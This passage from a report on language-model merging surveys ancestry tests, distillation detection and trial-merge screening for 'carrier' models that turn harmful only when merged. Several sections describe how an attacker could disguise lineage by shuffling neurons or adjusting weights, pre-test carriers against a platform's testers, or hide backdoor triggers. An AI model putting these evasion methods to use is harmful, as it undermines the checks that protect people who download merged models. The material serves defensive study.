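In a simple example, a parent is at (0, 0) and fine-tuning has moved its two children in unrelated directions, to (1, 0) and (0, 1). From the parent, the directions to the two children are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. From the first child, the directions to the parent and the other child are 45 degrees apart, so their cosine is 0.71. To decide which of two models is the parent, the tester calculates this cosine from each and picks the model with the lower value. In real language models, the cosine averaged 0.02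 from the parent and 0.55 from the child.

Across 176 language models in 16 families, the test picked the right parent 95.3% of the time with one witness and 99.4% with all available witnesses. A pick counted as right if it matched what the uploader had declared on Hugging Face, but such declarations are the kind of record the test would have to check. Most of the pairs were a base model and its direct descendant, so the results show little about longer family lines.

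The test can fail if the two children changed in similar ways, or if the witness moved much further than the child. It gives the right answer only if the cosine between the two children's changes is below half the ratio of the child's distance moved to the witness's. For a child that moved a hundredth as far as the witness, a cosine just over 0.005 reverses the answer. The method is also less accurate at distinguishing parent-child pairs from siblings, at 82.4% when both kinds of pair count equally.

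Merges are a harder case. Li, Zeng and colleagues merged pairs of siblings and compared each merge with the family's base model. With one witness, the test correctly picked the base as the ancestor about 96% to 97% of the time. They did not test whether it can distinguish a merge from the two models that went into it, and the geometry suggests that it would mistake the merge for their parent. In the example above, the average of the two children is at (½, ½). The children lie in opposite directions from the merge, with a cosine of −1, while the merge and the second child lie in the same direction from the first child, with a cosine of 1. The merge has the lower cosine, so the rule would label it the parent of the first child.

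Measurements on the *Stemma* page show a similar problem with distance. One merge was closer to the base model than either of its parents was, because averaging had partly cancelled their changes. A test that assumed later models are farther from the base would therefore have placed the merge before its parents. For merges, the page recommends inferring the direction of descent from the calculated mixture instead.

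### Fingerprints from outputs

None of these tests works on a model that people can use only through a website. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, November 2026) describes a way to fingerprint an image generator using only a set of 8 or 16 of its images, along with images from known generators that have been resized and compressed in the same way. The method passes the images through a network trained to distinguish generated images from real ones, keeps the measurements that best separate the known generators, and averages them over the set to produce the fingerprint.

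Fingerprints were calculated for 18 models with a known family tree, giving 153 pairs. The average distance between fingerprints was 3.30 within a family and 6.62 between families. The distances had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the number of steps between the models in the tree, which is enough to suggest a family but not to reconstruct the tree.

The method traced 551 of 576 image sets from lightly modified descendants to the right base, including sets from four merges, but it traced just 1 of 360 sets from models heavily fine-tuned towards a style such as anime. When the researchers replaced only the decoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the part that produces the final pixels, with the one from version 2.1, the method assigned all 24 sets to the wrong version.

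The merges' fingerprints fell between those of their parents, but not in proportion to the mixing weights. When one parent had a weight of 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75, the merge's fingerprint lay 14%, 29% or 47% of the way from the other parent's fingerprint to that parent's. Using these positions as estimates of the mixing weights would have underestimated that parent's share every time.

Outputs can also reveal relationships between language models. *LLM DNA* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the responses of 305 models to sequences of random words. The method separated related from unrelated pairs almost perfectly, with a score of about 0.99 where 0.5 is chance, and suggested some undocumented links. *TokenPrint* (2026), a study of 32 models, found that similarity increased with relatedness, but concluded that outputs cannot reliably establish a model's exact origin.

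### Ancestry through training data

Weight tests cannot detect distillation. In Thakur and Khoury's tests, students trained from scratch on a teacher's outputs scored 0.002 against their teachers, no higher than unrelated models. If a student and its teacher share a base model, a weight test will detect the shared base but not the distillation. This is a serious gap because subliminal learning passes on traits most easily between models with the same base.

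Finding the teacher requires a different kind of test. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much more probability a model assigns to each candidate teacher's answers than an earlier version of the same model does. The test picks the candidate with the largest increase, and it did so with almost perfect accuracy for 19 students that the researchers had trained themselves. It requires access to the models' probabilities, a suitable earlier version and a list of candidates that includes the real teacher.

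Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, use only text, comparing patterns in the order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. They tested 12 public models that descended from students of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and that other developers had since trained further. Their method identified DeepSeek-R1 for all 12 on each of four sets of prompts. On mathematics prompts, Rawat and colleagues' method identified DeepSeek-R1 for only 3 of the 12 when Jang and colleagues gave it an earlier version of the model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1.

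A negative result doesn't clear a model because, as Jang and colleagues note, it means only that the current outputs don't point to any of the candidates. Both teams studied students that had learned from written answers, so it is an open question whether either test would recognise a student trained on lists of numbers like those that passed on a preference for an animal.

### Deliberate disguise

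Shuffling the neurons or rotating the weights defeats three of modelDNA's four comparisons, leaving only the comparison of singular values. It would also prevent the program from calculating a mixture, because the sampled positions would no longer correspond. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a model suspicious if it matches on singular values but not on direct similarity. But they acknowledge that published attacks have defeated fingerprints that people had thought robust.

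The centred signatures withstand shuffling, but an attacker can also alter the weights specifically to lower the score. Thakur and Khoury tried this on a small network, but not on a language model. Lowering the score to the level of an unrelated model increased the network's error by only 1.5%, and bringing it reliably below that level increased the error by 12%. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an October method that still recognised related language models after merging, shuffling and attacks designed to defeat it, though such results cover only the attacks that the researchers thought of.

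An attacker who publishes two carriers has less freedom to disguise them than someone who publishes a stolen model. Other people must be able to merge the carriers with ordinary software, which works only if their neurons are still in the base model's order. Shuffling the neurons would hide the carriers' ancestry but also ruin the merge. Someone who publishes the finished merge doesn't have this constraint and could shuffle its neurons to hide which models went into it.

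### Tracing a known carrier

If someone finds a harmful merge with no recorded parents, calculating its mixture could show which models to examine. If a carrier is known, the tests could find descendants missing from its family record and show where an uploader has named the wrong parent.

These tests may also miss distant descendants. A model five equal merges away from a carrier has about 3% of the carrier's changes, which is less than the largest error in the NeuralPipe test. A test that wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models would also produce about 1,000 false matches in a search of 100,000 undocumented models. A match alone therefore justifies testing a model but not removing it.

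Ancestry tests also cannot distinguish a carrier from a clean relative. If one model fine-tuned from Llama 2 is a carrier and another is clean, modelDNA should correctly report Llama 2 as the parent of both. Cattle breeders use DNA both to confirm which bull fathered a calf and to check whether an animal carries a particular defect. The tests for models only identify parents. To find out which relatives of a harmful merge can contribute to the harm, someone still has to merge them and test the results.

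## How many trial merges are needed and what they miss

A trial merge shows directly whether two models are harmful when merged, but it shows little about any other pair. A collection of n models with the same base contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The 146 recorded descendants of IBM's Granite 3.1 make 10,585 pairs, and 10,000 compatible models make 49,995,000.

Testing the merges takes more work than making them. Ma and colleagues tested each merge with 400 harmful requests. At that rate, testing one merge for every pair of 10,000 models would produce about 20 billion answers to judge.

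A tester looking only for blatant harm can use much shorter tests. Suppose harmless merges answer 3% of harmful requests and a dangerous one answers 81%, close to what Li and colleagues measured for a Llama 3 merge before and after they altered its parents. The tester gives each merge 20 requests and flags any that answers at least 5. This test will almost never miss a dangerous merge, and will wrongly flag only about 1 in 3,900 harmless ones. It reduces the total to 1 billion answers, still far too many for most organisations. The shorter test would also miss harm that is limited to a few kinds of request.

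Researchers work on a much smaller scale. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit and Girrbach, 2025) compared six merging methods using four base models and 12 fine-tuned versions of each. That gives only 66 possible pairs per base model, or 264 in total.

### Panels of testers

Wheat breeders avoid making every possible cross by crossing each variety with a small set of testers, and a platform could do the same with merges. Merging each of 10,000 models with the same 20 testers takes about 200,000 merges, or 0.4% of all the pairs. But wheat breeders know which gene each tester has, while a platform looking for an undiscovered defect would have to choose its testers at random or by guesswork.

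The chance of finding a carrier then depends on how many partners would expose it. If a share p of all models would, n random testers all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Models that would expose the carrier | Chance that 20 testers miss it | Testers needed to reduce this to 1% | Merges needed for 10,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2% | 21 | 210,000 |
| 5% | 36% | 90 | 900,000 |
| 2% | 67% | 228 | 2.3 million |
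| Only one model | 99.6% | about 9,000 | 49.5 million |

The first row matches the earlier wheat example, in which 20 of 100 varieties would expose a variety with the Ne1 gene. The third row is close to what Bomblies and colleagues found in thale cress, where 1 strain in 46 produced the disease when crossed with the strain that carried DM2. In the last row, the panel tests the dangerous pair only if one of the two models is on it. Each model has a 0.2% chance of being on the panel, so the panel tests the pair about 0.4% of the time.

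Two models that an attacker designed for each other may well belong in the last row. An attacker who knows which testers a platform uses can also try a carrier against them before uploading it, so the platform should keep its testers secret or change them regularly.

### General and specific effects

Plant breeders distinguish a parent that does badly with most partners from one that does badly with a particular partner, using terms that the maize breeders Sprague and Tatum introduced in 1942. A line's general combining ability is how well its offspring perform on average, compared with all the crosses in the trial. A pair's specific combining ability is how far their offspring depart from the performance expected from the two lines' general combining abilities. *Griffing's Methods Comparison for General and Specific Combining Ability in Cucumber* explains that, statistically, general combining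 ability is a main effect and specific combining ability is an interaction.

Griffing (1956), in *Concept of General and Specific Combining Ability*, worked out how to calculate both from a diallel, a trial in which breeders cross a set of lines with each other. For merges, the formula is

score of a merge = mean of all merges + general effect of the first parent + general effect of the second parent + specific effect of the pair

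Suppose a tester merges six models, A to F, in all 15 possible pairs. The merge of A and B answers 81% of harmful requests, and the other 14 each answer 3%. The mean is (81 + 14 × 3) / 15 = 8.2%.

A's five merges average 18.6%, which is 10.4 points above the mean. This slightly understates A's general effect, because A is never merged with itself and so has cleaner partners than the other models do. With six models, the correction is to multiply by 5/4, which gives 13 points. B's general effect is the same. The merges of each of the other four models average 3%, or 5.2 points below the mean, and the same correction gives −6.5. The specific effects are what remains:

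| Merge | Score | Mean | Sum of general effects | Specific effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 81 | 8.2 | 26 | 46.8 |
| A or B with another model | 3 | 8.2 | 6.5 | −11.7 |
| Two other models | 3 | 8.2 | −13 | 7.8 |

A and B stand out in the general effects alone only because the group is so small. If there is one dangerous pair among N models, the general effect of each model in that pair is 78/N points, where 78 is the gap between 81% and 3%. With 10,000 models, this is less than 0.01 points, while the pair's specific effect is almost the full 78.

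A small panel can estimate a model's general effect well because every merge with that model provides information about it. At a harm rate of 3%, a test with 400 requests has a standard error of about 0.9 points. If the errors are independent, averaging over a panel of 20 models reduces it to 0.2, so the panel could detect a model that adds one point of harm with every partner. A specific effect shows up only when its two models are merged with each other, and 10,000 models have almost 50 million specific effects, compared with 10,000 general ones. If the panel consists of C and D, all the merges with A and B score 3%, so the panel can't distinguish these two carriers from E and F.

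A weakness in the base model would affect neither kind, because it would raise the mean of all the merges. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* describes such vulnerabilities, which merged models inherit from their shared base model. To notice them, a tester has to compare the mean with an outside standard as well as comparing the merges with each other.

Researchers disagree about which kind of effect matters more for ordinary skills. *Will it Merge?* describes what amounts to a panel test of 639 adapters for a small Llama model, each trained to correct the model's answer to one factual question. The researchers repeatedly merged each adapter with randomly chosen others and recorded how often the correction survived. Corrections that had survived every time also survived when the partners were adapters that usually merged badly, which is the paper's evidence that the partner matters little.

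This is partly because the researchers chose adapters that survive every merge, which are the least likely to be sensitive to their partners. An adapter that survived only half the time must have kept its correction with some partners and lost it with others. Zhou and colleagues argue that the partner and the method matter too, and found that some measures that predicted a good merge with one method predicted a bad one with another.

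Neither study measured harm. For a complementary defect, the concern is the specific effect of a pairing, because each carrier is harmless with most partners.

Maize breeders test in two stages. In the second, according to *The parametric restrictions of the Griffing diallel analysis model*, they cross inbred lines with each other to find the pairs that give the best hybrids. A platform could similarly use a panel of testers to select the 200 most suspicious models, then merge those with each other, which takes another 19,900 merges. This would find harmful pairs in which each model is slightly harmful with many partners, but it would miss two carriers that seem harmless when merged with every tester.

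### Merging many models at once

During the Second World War, American health officials saved on syphilis tests by mixing blood samples from several people and testing each person's sample separately only if the mixture was positive. Kupfer and Nisan (2022), in *Finding a Hidden Edge*, studied a version in which a tester can mix any set of items and learns only whether it contains at least one dangerous pair. *Complexity of learning matchings and half graphs via edge queries* (2025) gives the example of mixing chemicals to find out which ones react with each other.

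If exactly one pair among 10,000 is dangerous, 54 mixtures are enough to identify it. A simple version of the method puts a random half of the items in each mixture. About a quarter of the mixtures contain both dangerous items and test positive. The tester rules out every item missing from a positive mixture until only the dangerous pair remains.

The search is much harder if many pairs may be dangerous, because nearly every large mixture then tests positive. Kupfer and Nisan show that a plan fixed in advance must test every pair separately to guarantee finding a dangerous one. Choosing later mixtures based on earlier results reduces the number of tests. For 10,000 items, a guaranteed search then takes on the order of 20,000 tests in two rounds, or 400 in four.

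Software testers use a similar shortcut. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) considers a system with ten on-off switches, which has 1,024 possible settings. Six tests are enough to try every pair of switches in all four on-off combinations. The formula behind that number gives only 17 tests for 10,000 switches.

These savings depend on each item keeping its full effect in a large mixture. A switch does this, but averaging 5,000 models leaves each with only 1/5,000 of its change. In the 4ab example, where harm is four times the product of two changes, the harm would fall from 1 to less than a millionth.

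Smaller pools lose less. Mathematicians call a set of equal-sized groups that includes every pair at least once a covering design, and Gordon, Kuperberg and Patashnik (1995), in *New constructions for covering designs*, describe ways to build them. A merge of ten models covers 45 pairs, so covering all pairs of 10,000 models takes at least 1,111,000 such merges. For the 146 descendants of Granite, it takes at least 249. These are lower limits, and an actual design may need more. (*Covering Designs*, an online collection of the best known ones, stops below 100 items.)

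The next table combines these counts with the 4ab formula for a single dangerous pair. It assumes that a harm of 1 raises the harmful-response rate from 3% to 81% and that smaller harms raise it in proportion. The tester flags a merge that answers at least 5 of 20 requests, 6 of 40 or 24 of 400, depending on the test's length.

| Models averaged in each merge | Pairs covered by each merge | Harm if the pool contains the pair | Fewest merges | Requests per merge | Total answers | Chance of flagging a pool with the pair |
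|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50 million | 20 | 1 billion | nearly 100% |
| 4 | 6 | 0.25 | 8.3 million | 40 | 333 million | 91% |
| 10 | 45 | 0.04 | 1.1 million | 400 | 444 million | 57% |

Pools of ten need far fewer merges, but the signal is so weak that each merge needs a much longer test, and the tester would still miss the pair more than 40% of the time. Pools of four are the better choice. In each plan, the tester would flag fewer than 15,000 harmless merges by chance and could retest them. But real models may not respond in proportion to the defect's strength. If a model switches abruptly from refusing to answering, a weakened defect might not show at all.

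Adding the task vectors in full would avoid the dilution, but it can badly damage ordinary abilities, as it did in the tests by Aharon and colleagues.

Averaging also damages some abilities much more than others. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, merged 25 random groups of eight public adapters. In two-thirds of the groups, at least one task lost more than 30% of its original score, and only one group stayed within 10% on every task. When they averaged eight fine-tuned versions of a Qwen model, accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews fell only from 96.0% to 94.5%, but accuracy on a test of what pronouns refer to fell from 78.9% to 19.7%. A harmful ability could disappear from a pool in the same way and return when someone merges only two of the models, so a clean result for a pool is weak evidence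 that its members are safe to merge.

A platform that already knows some pairs are dangerous has to keep each pair out of the same pool, or the pool will fail and the platform will learn nothing new. Serra and colleagues note that once some pairs are forbidden, covering all the remaining pairs with as few tests as possible is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Heuristics can still find good plans, though not always the shortest.

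### Choosing likely pairs

People will never merge most of the 50 million pairs. Wei, Kang and colleagues found 14,455 merges with usable family records on Hugging Face, which is fewer than the number of trial merges a panel of two testers would require for 10,000 models. A platform could therefore test each combination when somebody first uploads it, and use its remaining capacity on pairs of popular models that people are likely to merge next. An attacker who wants a harmful merge to spread would also have to choose models that people use.

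A pedigree can shorten the list further. Of Granite's 146 descendants, 13 are quantized copies of the IBM model, which differ from it only by rounding. Leaving them out reduces the number of pairs from 10,585 to 8,778. Most of the family descends from the IBM model's five fine-tuned children, which make only 10 pairs. Testing these pairs first makes sense because an inherited change is usually strongest in the model where it first arose and weaker in later merges. These tests would miss changes that people introduced in later generations. Hu and colleagues' results on kinship suggest testing the most distantly related of the later pairs first, except where users are likely to add task vectors in full.

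Forecasts from the weights might narrow the search too. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a score based on how much the parents' task vectors vary. Of 14 predictions made before evaluating the merges, 12 were correct. Across 22 merges from four model families, the score exceeded its threshold only for merges that damaged the model. Like MergeProbe, the system by Tang and colleagues that recommends which adapters to merge, it predicts lost ability, so a pair of carriers that merged without losing any could still get a good score. The paper calls for separate safety tests.

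A platform should reserve some of its trial merges for pairs chosen at random. If it tests only the pairs that a forecast flags, it won't find out how many dangerous pairs the forecast misses.

### Finding the parents responsible

If a merge fails a safety test, its maker can find the cause by remaking it, leaving out one parent at a time. For a merge with ten parents, this takes ten more merges, whereas testing every pair would take 45.

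When the maker removes a parent from a trial merge, the other parents should keep their mixing weights. If the maker removes one of three equal parents and averages the other two, their shares rise from a third to a half, which can change the harm by itself. In the 4ab example, averaging the two carriers with a clean model gives a harm of 0.44. Averaging only the carriers raises the harm to 1, so a careless tester might conclude that the clean model had been protecting the merge. Setting the clean model's weight to zero instead, so that the base model makes up the missing third, leaves the harm at 0.44.

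Different causes leave different patterns:

| Result of removing one parent at a time | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The harm disappears without one particular parent | One-parent harm, or a parent that is harmful with any of several others |
| The harm disappears without either of two parents | A complementary defect in that pair |
| The harm disappears without any one of three parents | A defect that needs all three |
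| The harm remains whichever parent is removed | More than one separate cause, or a fault in the base model |

For the first row, the maker can tell the two causes apart by testing the suspected parent alone at the same mixing weight. For the last row, the maker can test the base model and then remove parents two at a time.

Aharon and colleagues used a similar comparison to identify the adapter with the wrong base model. They also tried a more elaborate method that removes overlap between the adapters' changes. It improved the score by only about 2 points over simple addition, while replacing the faulty adapters improved it by 11.1.

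The comparison is less reliable with TIES, which keeps only the changes to each weight that match the dominant direction across the parents. Removing a parent can reverse that direction and bring back changes that the original merge had dropped. With DARE, the maker has to use the same random seed each time, or the random deletions will differ between merges. If the harm is rare, the maker also has to test each version on enough requests to show that a difference isn't chance.

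### What a trial merge can miss

A backdoor stays hidden unless the tester happens to use its trigger. Guessing the trigger is impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word triggers. More trial merges do not help, since even a merge of the right pair of models will pass if it is tested without the trigger.

Testers also need to use jailbreaks and plain prompts, because fixed or neatly formatted requests can hide a problem, as they did in tests by Ma and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues. Programming tests that run the code a model writes can't replace these prompts, because they did not reliably show the interaction that Zhu and colleagues had measured.

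Because a broken merge can look safe, Ma and colleagues report ability alongside safety. In their results, adding a mathematics skill to Qwen and Llama seemed to improve safety by making the models refuse slightly more often, but this increase was largely a scoring error, mostly on requests involving copyright.

Some harm may need three or more parents. Ten thousand models make about 167 billion groups of three, and even the Granite family makes 508,080. Evidence from software offers some reassurance. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a guide from the American standards agency NIST, reports that most of the failures NIST studied involved one or two factors, progressively fewer involved three or more, and none or almost none involved more than six. But NIST warns that testing pairs is not enough, and in the yeast crosses described earlier, most harmful interactions involved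 more than two genes. Nobody knows whether merged models are more like the software or the yeast. Merging a pool of models tests many groups of three at once, but it dilutes three-parent harm even more than two-parent harm. If harm is 27abc, where a, b and c are the three parents' shares of the merge, it falls from 1 when only those three are averaged to 0.027 when ten models are.

Each trial also uses one set of mixing weights and one merging method. Trying all 36 weight combinations in Zhu and colleagues' grid with a 20-tester panel would increase the number of merges from 200,000 to 7.2 million. If harm follows the 4ab formula, equal weights are the best choice for a single merge by averaging, and any split between 0.3 and 0.7 produces at least 84% of the maximum harm.

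Other traits respond differently. When Ma and colleagues added the changes from a public "uncensored" model, the harmful-response rate rose steadily with the mixing weight, reaching 61% for Qwen and 54% for Llama. A trial at a low weight would have understated the danger. The hazardous-knowledge scores in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, however, hardly changed. A reasonable compromise would be to test each pair once in equal parts and once with both task vectors added in full. This would still miss unusual settings such as negative weights, which subtract a parent's changes. Aharon and colleagues' merge did best on a small set of mathematics problems when the mathematics adapter had a weight of −0.5.

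They had chosen that weight by searching, and on the full test the resulting merge did no better than the standard methods. Searching for the most harmful mixing weights can mislead a tester in the same way, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. The tester can avoid this by choosing the weights with one set of requests and measuring the harm with another. Anyone who publishes the result should name the partners, method, mixing weights and kinds of request used, so that users don't mistake an untested combination for a safe one.
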